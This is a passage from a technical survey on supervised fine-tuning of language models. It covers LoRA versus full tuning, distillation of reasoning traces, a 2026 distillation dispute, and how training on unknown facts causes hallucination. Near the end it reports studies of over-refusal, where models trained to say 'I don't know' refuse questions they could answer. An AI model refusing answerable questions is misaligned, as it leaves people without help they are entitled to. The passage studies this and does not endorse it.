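With LoRA, the tuned models stayed close to their base models on all three measures. Most of the divergence came in the first 5% of the tokens in each sentence. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that LoRA mainly teaches a model how to begin its sentences, and that the rest comes from pretraining. Increasing the training data from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000 barely changed how far these models moved from their base models or how good their answers were. Full fine-tuning changed the token probabilities much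 more, and did so throughout the sentence.

The larger changes from full fine-tuning made the answers worse. GPT-4 rated a model tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples as more factual and more useful than the same model after full fine-tuning on 326,000. On medical questions, LoRA with 1,000 general examples also beat full fine-tuning on 52,000 medical ones.

To find the source of the errors, four experts marked phrases that were false or unhelpful. A text search found about 72% of these phrases in the training data. The experts then read the matching training examples and judged whether the model had taken the phrase from an example about a similar concept. They found such a link for 87% of 1,000 phrases from fully fine-tuned models, but for 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. When one fully fine-tuned model was asked about the largest and shortest words in English, its answer reused phrases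 from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. When another was asked what causes the northern lights, it described where to see them.

Copying the style of the training answers also caused errors. After full fine-tuning on LIMA's long answers, a model often began its answers correctly and then lengthened them with invented details. Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4 to shorten the training answers and tuned the model again. Its answers had less depth but scored higher for factuality and helpfulness.

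A serious weakness of the comparison is that Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.00005, for both training methods. That is close to the best rate that O'Neill and colleagues found for full fine-tuning, but LoRA usually needs a rate at least ten times higher. The LoRA models may have stayed close to their base models, and gained little from more data, partly because the rate was too low. The experiment suggests that a small change to the model was safer than a large one with these datasets, but it doesn't show that LoRA can't teach new skills.

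The study also covers only single-turn chat, models from 2023 and open datasets. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 beat all the models the researchers tuned, and they attribute this to preference training or better data. They note that data designed for a particular skill, such as step-by-step mathematics, might give different results. The abstract's claim that instruction tuning "fails to enhance knowledge or skills" is therefore too broad.

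### When the usual format is unavailable

If style and content were separate, a small restriction on style should leave the content intact. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, tested this with 40 ordinary requests and eight restrictions on punctuation, lists or common words, such as "Do not use any commas in your response". GPT-4o compared the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the restrictions lowered the average rating by 17% to 48%.

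The answers lost content as well as length. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in three models' unrestricted answers to a sample of eight prompts, and only about half of those claims also appeared in the restricted answers. Ten human evaluators, who didn't know which answer was which, found losses of similar size. Even telling Qwen 2.5 7B to leave out conversational openings such as "Certainly!" cut its average answer from 448 words to 113.

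The models could often write a fuller answer under the same restriction. In a smaller test, the researchers had each model answer freely, then rewrite its answer without commas or without the word "the". Llama's rewritten answers were 96% as long as its unrestricted ones, compared with 49% when it followed the restriction from the start. For Mistral, the figures were 91% and 52%, and for Qwen 59% and 13%. The tuned models still had the knowledge, but they seemed to depend on a familiar form of answer to use it.

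The same restrictions had smaller and less consistent effects on base models. The table shows the change in GPT-4o's ratings, in per cent.

| Restriction | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned | Qwen 2.5 7B, base | Mistral 7B, tuned | Mistral 7B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | −31 | −18 | −71 | −2 | −24 | −8 |
| No "the" | −24 | −23 | −51 | +5 | −20 | −24 |
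| No bullet points or lists | −17 | +12 | −18 | +16 | −3 | −6 |
| Average of all eight | −26 | −8 | −48 | +7 | −17 | −11 |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning creates the fragility. The evidence is strong for Qwen but weaker for Llama and Mistral, where banning "the" hurt the base models about as much as the tuned versions. Base models also had fewer points to lose, since their unrestricted answers scored around 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned models. The comparison also depends on how often the base models obeyed, because a model that ignored an instruction to avoid commas would lose nothing from it.

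Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested released models, which have often had preference training as well as SFT, so their experiment can't show which stage caused the problem. It does show that restricting a model's style can also remove much of the content, so style isn't just a surface layer.

### Does more data improve reasoning?

The main challenge to the claim that a few examples are enough comes from tasks with known answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly according to a power law:

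P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and task. If b were 4, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the curve can describe only part of the range. But the models were still improving well beyond 100 examples.

The researchers also tuned Llama 3 8B on either 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 examples of the task being tested. A thousand examples produced a large gain only when they came from that task. On school mathematics, the model tuned on LIMA got 14.7% of the answers right and the one tuned on mathematics got 46.5%. On multi-step questions, the scores were 21% and 36%.

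GPT-4o gave the opposite result on mathematics when it judged the answers using the comparison prompt from LIMA. It preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-tuned model's 0.24% of the time. The original LIMA results came from preferences of this kind, so they could easily have missed large differences in reasoning.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the models' errors to separate format from reasoning. Nearly all the improvement in formatting came within the first 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and calculation kept falling after that. This fits Kung and Peng's finding that one example per task taught T5 to give permitted labels and that more data then raised its accuracy. It also explains how LIMA's ratings could level off in tests where style counted heavily.

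Better accuracy still doesn't prove that the model gained a new ability, since it may have already had the necessary skills and learned to use them more reliably. A further test makes it less likely that format alone explains the improvement. The researchers trained two models on recent news and also put the relevant news item in the prompt. Both models answered every direct question about the news correctly, so both could answer in the right format. On questions that needed a second step of reasoning, the model previously trained on other multi-step questions scored 71%, and the other scored 51%.

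Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of the change is superficial. They froze every layer of a Llama 2 base model except the last, which produces the token scores, and trained that layer to imitate the chat version's token probabilities. This could change which words the model favoured but not how it processed the text. On average across two model sizes, the trained model reproduced all of the chat version's gain on the safety tests, 78% of its gain in truthfulness and 58% of its gain in mathematics. The smaller model's mathematics score rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the full chat model and 5.8% for the base model tuned on LIMA.

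Chen and colleagues conclude that the remaining gains require deeper changes, especially for reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also concludes that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier work suggested. But the result for mathematics depends on defining "superficial" as anything a new output layer can learn, and a change elsewhere in the network might be just as simple.

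### Measuring how much information tuning adds

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition that doesn't depend on where the change happens. They measure how much information someone must add to a base model before it reaches a given score:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

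T is the task, δ is the required score, θ is the base model's weights and P is a computer program that can use the model. The formula gives the length of the shortest program that reaches the required score. In this framework, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks would need a long program without the base model but only a short one with it.

The program can adapt the model with a prompt, a set of training examples or a small set of LoRA weights. The researchers compress prompts and examples before counting their length, and they don't count the base model or standard software libraries. This lets them compare evidence that previously looked unrelated, because a set of examples like LIMA's, a prompt like URIAL's and a LoRA adapter can all be measured by program length in bits.

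Without adaptation, the base models of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That is far too little information to teach arithmetic and English from scratch, so the base model must already have contained most of what it needed. The researchers used checkpoints from the first stage of pretraining, before the mid-training in which Olmo 3's developers deliberately added instruction data.

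Higher scores required much longer programs. A program of 151 kilobytes brought the same model to 78.4%, and the largest programs improved little on that. On IFEval, the models needed slightly more than 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores. Prompts made the first gains most efficiently, training examples were best for programs of medium length, and LoRA weights gave the highest scores.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these results to answer some of the critics. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that a few examples don't bring a model to its maximum score, but the new definition measures how much information is needed to reach each score, and doesn't require a few examples to reach the maximum. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used Olmo 3 7B to test Chen and colleagues' method of retraining the output layer, and found that it produced neither short programs nor high scores, so the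 limits of that method don't show that reasoning needs a large change.

The definition has limits. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the measured lengths are only upper bounds. The researchers also don't set a length below which a change counts as superficial, so two people can accept all the measurements and still disagree about the hypothesis. Finally, a program's length shows how much information it contains, but not whether that information is new to the model.

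The comparison with fully post-trained models is the hardest to reconcile with the strongest form of the hypothesis. Post-training made high scores much easier to reach. For post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further gain, whereas the Olmo 3 7B base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics. But post-training also raised the best score. No program the researchers tried got the SmolLM3 base model above 58.4% in mathematics, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%. Its post-training data included problems from the benchmark's training set, which may explain part of the gain. The rest could be a new ability, or an existing one that the researchers' methods failed to bring out.

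## Can a model gain a stronger model's abilities by copying its answers?

If tuning can give a model abilities that its base model lacked, those abilities might come from a stronger model's answers. In early 2023, copying them this way looked easy. Alpaca had learned from an OpenAI model's answers, and the developers of Vicuna, a LLaMA model tuned on shared ChatGPT conversations, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Some people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach and found that the imitating models had picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its ability. Part of that finding no longer holds, largely because developers began copying a different kind of answer.

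### The 2023 experiment

Gudibande and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Most of this data came from about 50,000 conversations on ShareGPT, and the rest came from Discord channels and a public dataset of ChatGPT's answers. They called this broad imitation because the data covered whatever users had asked.

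About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. More training data hardly changed the ratings, but a larger base model raised them.

However, broad imitation left the models no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on three benchmarks: MMLU, a coding test and Natural Questions (a set of short factual questions). On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31.

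Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions and trained fresh copies of the models on them. The larger model's score on Natural Questions rose to 27 and the smaller one's to 22.

They attribute this to style being easier to copy than knowledge. Nearly every ChatGPT answer has the same tone and layout, so a student model sees thousands of examples of them. A particular fact may appear once or never, and the imitation data was roughly a thousandth the size of the pretraining data. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA also wrote one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the student with the most training and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. Asked to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, one student wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing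 summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong, which crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss.

Gudibande and colleagues advised open-source developers to build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. They still considered imitation data a useful, cheap substitute for human-written answers when the base model was already strong. Their view that fine-tuning extracts knowledge the model already has is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

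The Natural Questions scores probably exaggerate both the harm and the benefit. The test counts exact matches, so a wordy reply can be marked wrong even if it contains the right name. Some of the drop after broad imitation may therefore come from format. Some of the gain after narrow imitation may too, since 6,000 pairs can't have covered many of the facts in the test. The lack of any gain on MMLU and coding is harder to attribute to format. But the student models were small, and the researchers noted that more advanced ways of collecting data might work better.

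### From answers to worked reasoning

One change was to ask the teacher model for explanations. For Orca (2023), researchers collected a million GPT-4 responses to prompts that included directions such as "justify your response". Its successor, Orca 2, used another 817,000. Zhang and colleagues report that this data let small models match or beat models five to ten times their size. This comparison can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the quantity of GPT-4 output.

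The larger change came in early 2025 with reasoning models whose chains of thought users could read. These models try an approach, check it, and go back if it fails. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 671-billion-parameter model of this kind, mainly with RL. They used it to generate 800,000 examples, then ran SFT on those examples for six open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, with no RL afterwards. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for its teacher and 9.3% for GPT-4o.

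Other groups soon got large gains from far less data. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used 17,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 from a Google model, and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 from a mixture of models and human experts. All three trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

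| Study | Training examples | AIME 2024 before (%) | AIME 2024 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 800,000 | – | 72.6 |
| Li, Cao and colleagues | 17,000 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| Ye and colleagues | 817 | 16.5 | 57.1 |

The three "before" scores belong to the same untuned model, yet they differ by ten points. One problem is worth 3.3 points and the groups tested in different ways, so the table is no basis for ranking the three smaller datasets. But the gains are much too large to be noise. The small datasets also took a lot of work to build. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and used several strong models to discard the easy ones.

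Smaller students seem to need more data. The 17,000 DeepSeek-R1 examples that brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 56.7% brought a 7-billion-parameter model to only 14.3%, according to *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025). Their own datasets raised the smaller model's score to 29.3% with 114,000 examples, 60.7% with about a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million, although they also improved the questions and changed the teacher. The model trained on 1.2 million examples beat DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests.

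Copying a teacher can work better than RL. Guo and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter base model more than 10,000 steps of RL without any of the teacher's examples, and it reached 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) puts the difference at 13.1 points on average across four tests. In a similar comparison by Mistral, the difference was only 1.8 points. Neither comparison counts the resources needed to train the teacher in the first place.

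These gains could still come from using existing skills more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student solved more problems than its base model however many attempts both had, which suggests it had learned something new. The RL-trained models in the same study solved only problems that their base models could also solve with enough attempts. The distillation result comes from a single student, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that copying only changes style.

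### Why a trace may transfer more than an answer

Suppose a teacher model multiplies 17 by 24. If the training answer is just "408", the student has to produce the result without intermediate steps, and the update mostly ties those digits to that question. If the answer works through 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, each step follows from the text before it by an operation the student can probably already do. The student then practises a procedure that also works for other numbers. Facts don't break down into steps like this, and learning who sang one song doesn't help the student with the next. This may be why imitation failed on Natural Questions and later succeeded on mathematics.

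Long traces also help because they contain mistakes followed by corrections, so the student gets some practice at recovering from errors, which ordinary SFT data rarely provides. In addition, they teach the student to write more before answering, and so to use more computation. Muennighoff and colleagues tested the effect of this extra computation separately. When their trained model tried to stop reasoning, they blocked the marker that ends it and added the word "Wait". This raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7% without further training.

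To find out which parts of a trace matter, Li, Cao and colleagues damaged 4,618 correct traces in various ways and trained a separate copy of the 32-billion-parameter model on each version. The "wrong answer" version instead used 4,618 traces that had ended in a mistake. Scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 56.7 |
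| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning deleted, final worked solution kept | 49.5 |

The last row comes closest to comparing traces directly with answers. The model was trained on correct solutions with step-by-step explanations, but without the search that led to them, and it performed worse than before training. Similarly, when Ye and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 conventional worked solutions, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. Both experiments started with a well-tuned assistant, so training on tidy solutions may have replaced better methods it had already learned. A base model might have improved with the same training.

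Deleting two-thirds of the steps led to a failure much like the one in 2023. The student model used typical reasoning phrases 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but scored 53.5.

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The first claim is well supported, but the second is too strong. Correct traces raised the score by only 9.6 points, and a third of that gain was lost when the model trained on wrong answers. Still, a student model can clearly learn from flawed reasoning. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the answers in Muennighoff and colleagues' dataset correct, and Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers without finding one that helped significantly.

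### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

A student model can learn a procedure from a trace only if it can follow the trace. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained students of different sizes on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long with short reasoning from two 32-billion-parameter teachers, and solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives the average scores of five of the Qwen2.5 students on five mathematics tests.

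| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Student models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short reasoning than on long reasoning. The evidence against large teachers is weaker, because their disadvantage had disappeared by the time students reached 3 billion parameters. Training the 3-billion-parameter student on one part long reasoning and four parts short raised its score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone.

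Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran these experiments and added a missing comparison with the students' scores before training. In most cases, training had made the student worse whichever teacher it used, so the original study had mostly compared how much the students' scores fell. The original study had also kept only problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of the stronger teacher's main advantages.

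Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead, and trained on every correct answer each teacher gave. When they compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion one, training helped consistently on 11 tasks, and on eight of these the smallest students still tended to learn more from the smaller teacher. When they compared short with long reasoning, they saw the same pattern on only two of ten tasks. They recommend the better teacher when two candidates differ greatly in performance, but that advice rests mainly on a couple of tasks and on single training runs. The better teacher's advantage came mostly from solving more problems and so supplying more examples.

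Even for larger students, a teacher's own test score doesn't reliably predict how well its students will perform. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, although QwQ-32B scored lower on the tests. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) used questions from the same OpenThoughts dataset and reports the opposite: a later version of DeepSeek-R1 was the best of three teachers, and QwQ-32B was the worst. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which covers models that carry out software tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest candidate but the worst teacher. Its student scored about five points lower on one test than the student of GLM 4.7, an older and weaker model. No single explanation fits all three results, so developers have to try several teachers.

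The best length for a trace is also unsettled. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer, and the best length is shorter for more capable models. Li, Yue and colleagues, however, found that more capable students gained more from long traces.

### What the student has to know already

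Ye and colleagues also trained an older model, Qwen1.5, on their 817 examples. It has the same size and architecture as Qwen2.5 but was pretrained on less mathematics and code, and of lower quality. After training on the examples, Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% on AIME and Qwen2.5 scored 57.1%. The older model presumably started lower too, so the gap overstates the difference in how much the two models learned from the traces. Still, the 817 examples clearly didn't make up for the older model's weaker pretraining.

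DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, shows the same limit. It scored 28.9% on the AIME math competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, but trailed GPT-4o by 33.8% to 49.9% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test that depends much more on knowledge.

The 2023 study was right that copying chat answers gives a student model little knowledge, that human raters can mistake style for ability, and that a better base model helps more than extra imitation data. The small datasets of 2025 worked because their developers started from much better base models. The study's broader conclusion, that copying does little for problem solving and coding, no longer holds, and the study's own success with narrow imitation was already evidence against it.

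### The dispute over distillation in 2026

Distillation on long reasoning traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1 is now the main way to build small reasoning models, according to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026). The practice is legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of breaking such terms. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, partly through resellers that hid who was asking. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said distillation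 was a neutral technique that American companies also use, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation achieved. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

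DeepSeek's case shows how hard the question is to settle. Guo and colleagues write that they did not deliberately include OpenAI's output in the final phase of pretraining DeepSeek-R1's base model, but that some web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI models. The US agencies say DeepSeek copied American models to train R1 and V3. The models they list as sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after the original R1 and can't have contributed to it, though they could have helped with later versions. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model with and without the American models' output, which only the companies themselves could do.

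## Does fine-tuning on new facts make a model hallucinate?

SFT examples from a human expert or a teacher model often include facts that the student model's pretraining never covered, and SFT trains the student to reproduce them anyway. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an April 2023 lecture that this teaches models to hallucinate, meaning to present false statements fluently as fact. Berkeley News covers the lecture in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*, and The Decoder reports the argument and its main example.

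### Schulman's argument

Suppose a model is fine-tuned to answer "Solo" to the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" If the base model has never learned this fact and gives "Solo" a probability of 0.02, the loss on that token is high, about 3.9. Training can lower it in two ways. The weights can store this one fact, which helps with no other question. They can also shift toward naming some plausible film whenever a question asks for one, which lowers the loss on many examples at once. The second change carries over to new questions, where it produces made-up answers.

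Now suppose the model already gives the correct answer about the film, "Solo", a probability of 0.9, but the person writing the training answer doesn't know it and writes "I don't know". The update lowers the probability of "Solo" and raises that of the refusal's first word, which trains the model to refuse a question it could answer. The loss depends only on the target text, and the writer can't tell which questions the model can already answer.

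The language researcher Yoav Goldberg (2023) restated the argument in a post and pointed out that both problems affect models trained on ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT and the student model have learned different facts. Schulman proposed using SFT to teach a model how to express uncertainty and RL to teach it when to do so, since a score can penalise wrong answers even if no one knows in advance which facts the model has learned. Goldberg concluded that questions of this kind require RL. The argument was then still a conjecture about how training generalises.

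### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning on new facts makes a model hallucinate, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They asked the model short factual questions, each with ten different few-shot prompts. For each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories based on these answers.

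| Category | Most probable answer | Random samples | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | – | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | – | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

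They then built training sets of equal size, with the share of Unknown examples ranging from 0% to 100%, and trained for up to 50 epochs, by which time the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. It gave an answer to every question, right or wrong, and the researchers measured hallucination as a drop in accuracy.

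The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones, and then fell. With a half-Unknown training set, accuracy dropped from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs. With only Unknown examples, it dropped from 37.5% to 25.8%. Training on these new facts also made the model get facts wrong that it already knew, as accuracy on HighlyKnown questions dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%.

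A linear regression summarises the relationship:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the training examples are Unknown, learning all of them should therefore lower accuracy by about 8.3 × 0.5, or 4.2 points, which is close to the measured fall. The equation accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

This also explains why early stopping helped. When training stopped at the peak, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 epochs, models trained without them did much better than models trained with them. Early stopping is harder to apply to a broad instruction mixture, though, since each task may peak at a different time. Kopiczko and colleagues got their best results by training on long chains of thought for dozens of epochs,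 which could do harm if the data also contained many new facts.

Training only on MaybeKnown examples gave the best score, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training only on HighlyKnown examples. The difference came mainly from MaybeKnown test questions. SFT had made half-known facts easier to retrieve, so it did more than teach a format. This may also explain why 6,000 question-and-answer pairs helped so much on Natural Questions in the 2023 imitation study. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 took such findings into account and matched their tuning examples to the model's pretraining knowledge.

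### What a model falls back on

If a model has no answer to a question, something still has to determine what it writes. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that the unfamiliar training examples do. Where training can't easily fit each of these examples separately, it can still lower their total loss with a single blind guess:

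P_guess = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, s_i)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, s_i is the target for example i, and P is the same for every question. The P that minimizes the SFT loss gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among those examples.

Kang and colleagues tested this by tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They trained one model on data where the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and another on data where those answers were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

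They ran a similar test with short trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". The tuned model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. A control model was trained with just as many "I don't know" answers, assigned to random questions, and its refusals were unrelated to how familiar the test questions were. The training data therefore has to pair "I don't know" with unfamiliar questions for the model to learn when to say it, which is the point of Schulman's second case.

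### Guessing or interference?

Gekhman and colleagues also tested seven types of fact that were absent from the training data, and found that learning Unknown examples lowered accuracy on these facts too. They inferred that the model had learned a general habit of giving unsupported answers. Later work by an overlapping group suggests another mechanism.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93% and ended at 78%. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen and the Llama model showed the same pattern.

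To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the small Qwen invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had city-like names such as "Bergadena", and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were city-like, but codes never lowered it by more than four points at any scale. At 10,000 places, making the names more code-like reduced the loss from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and finally 2.1. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names. If the cause were a general habit of guessing, both kinds of name should have done equal harm.

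That is good evidence about questions the model used to answer correctly, but the test included no others. Schulman's argument concerns questions the model has no answer to. The model might also have learned to guess only when the prompt contains a code. Both mechanisms could contribute, and the model could also be borrowing phrases from similar training examples, as Ghosh and colleagues found.

The damage was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, the small Qwen model ended 2.6 points below its starting accuracy on known facts, and 7.4 below the highest accuracy in any of the runs. Two changes to training prevented even this:

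- **Self-distillation** adds a penalty for moving away, in KL divergence, from an early snapshot of the model. In the main experiment, it cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to two, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On Alpaca, accuracy on known facts ended 3.1 points above the start.
- **Training only the attention layers** kept the model from learning almost any new facts. On Alpaca, accuracy ended 4.3 points above the start, but the AlpacaEval score was 47.2%, compared with 50.5% for standard SFT and 52.3% for self-distillation.

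### Training a model to admit ignorance

*R-Tuning* (2023) describes a fix in which developers check which training questions the model can already answer, keep those answers, and train the model to decline the rest. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on their training set, in which half the examples were Unknown, by replacing every Unknown answer with "I don't know". At the early-stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. With standard SFT, the model had answered every question and got 43.0% right.

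Across all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Longer training also stopped reducing accuracy on the questions the model answered. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

The usual side effect is over-refusal. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes it partly to conflicting labels on similar questions. For example, a model may know the capital of one district but not of its neighbour. Its internal representations of the two questions are nearly identical, but it is trained to answer one and to say "I don't know" to the other, which can make it refuse both.

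Papers also differ on how well trained refusal generalizes. *R-Tuning* describes it as a general skill that works across tasks. By contrast, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports on a model trained with RL, where half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. On test prompts without the instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions was zero. The paper recommends putting the instruction in the system prompt.

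The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that teaching a model to refuse harmful requests before teaching it to admit ignorance substantially reduced its general ability and factual accuracy. The reverse order preserved both.

### Matching the answers to the model

A long answer usually mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, so replacing the whole answer with a refusal also discards the facts it knows. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared ways of editing the answers instead. They trained Qwen3 4B on 3,468 OpenAssistant examples and had it write about 500 varied subjects and 500 people with Wikipedia pages.

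Their main method, Recall Rewrite, splits each training answer into claims. For every factual claim, a stronger model writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known. The stronger model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

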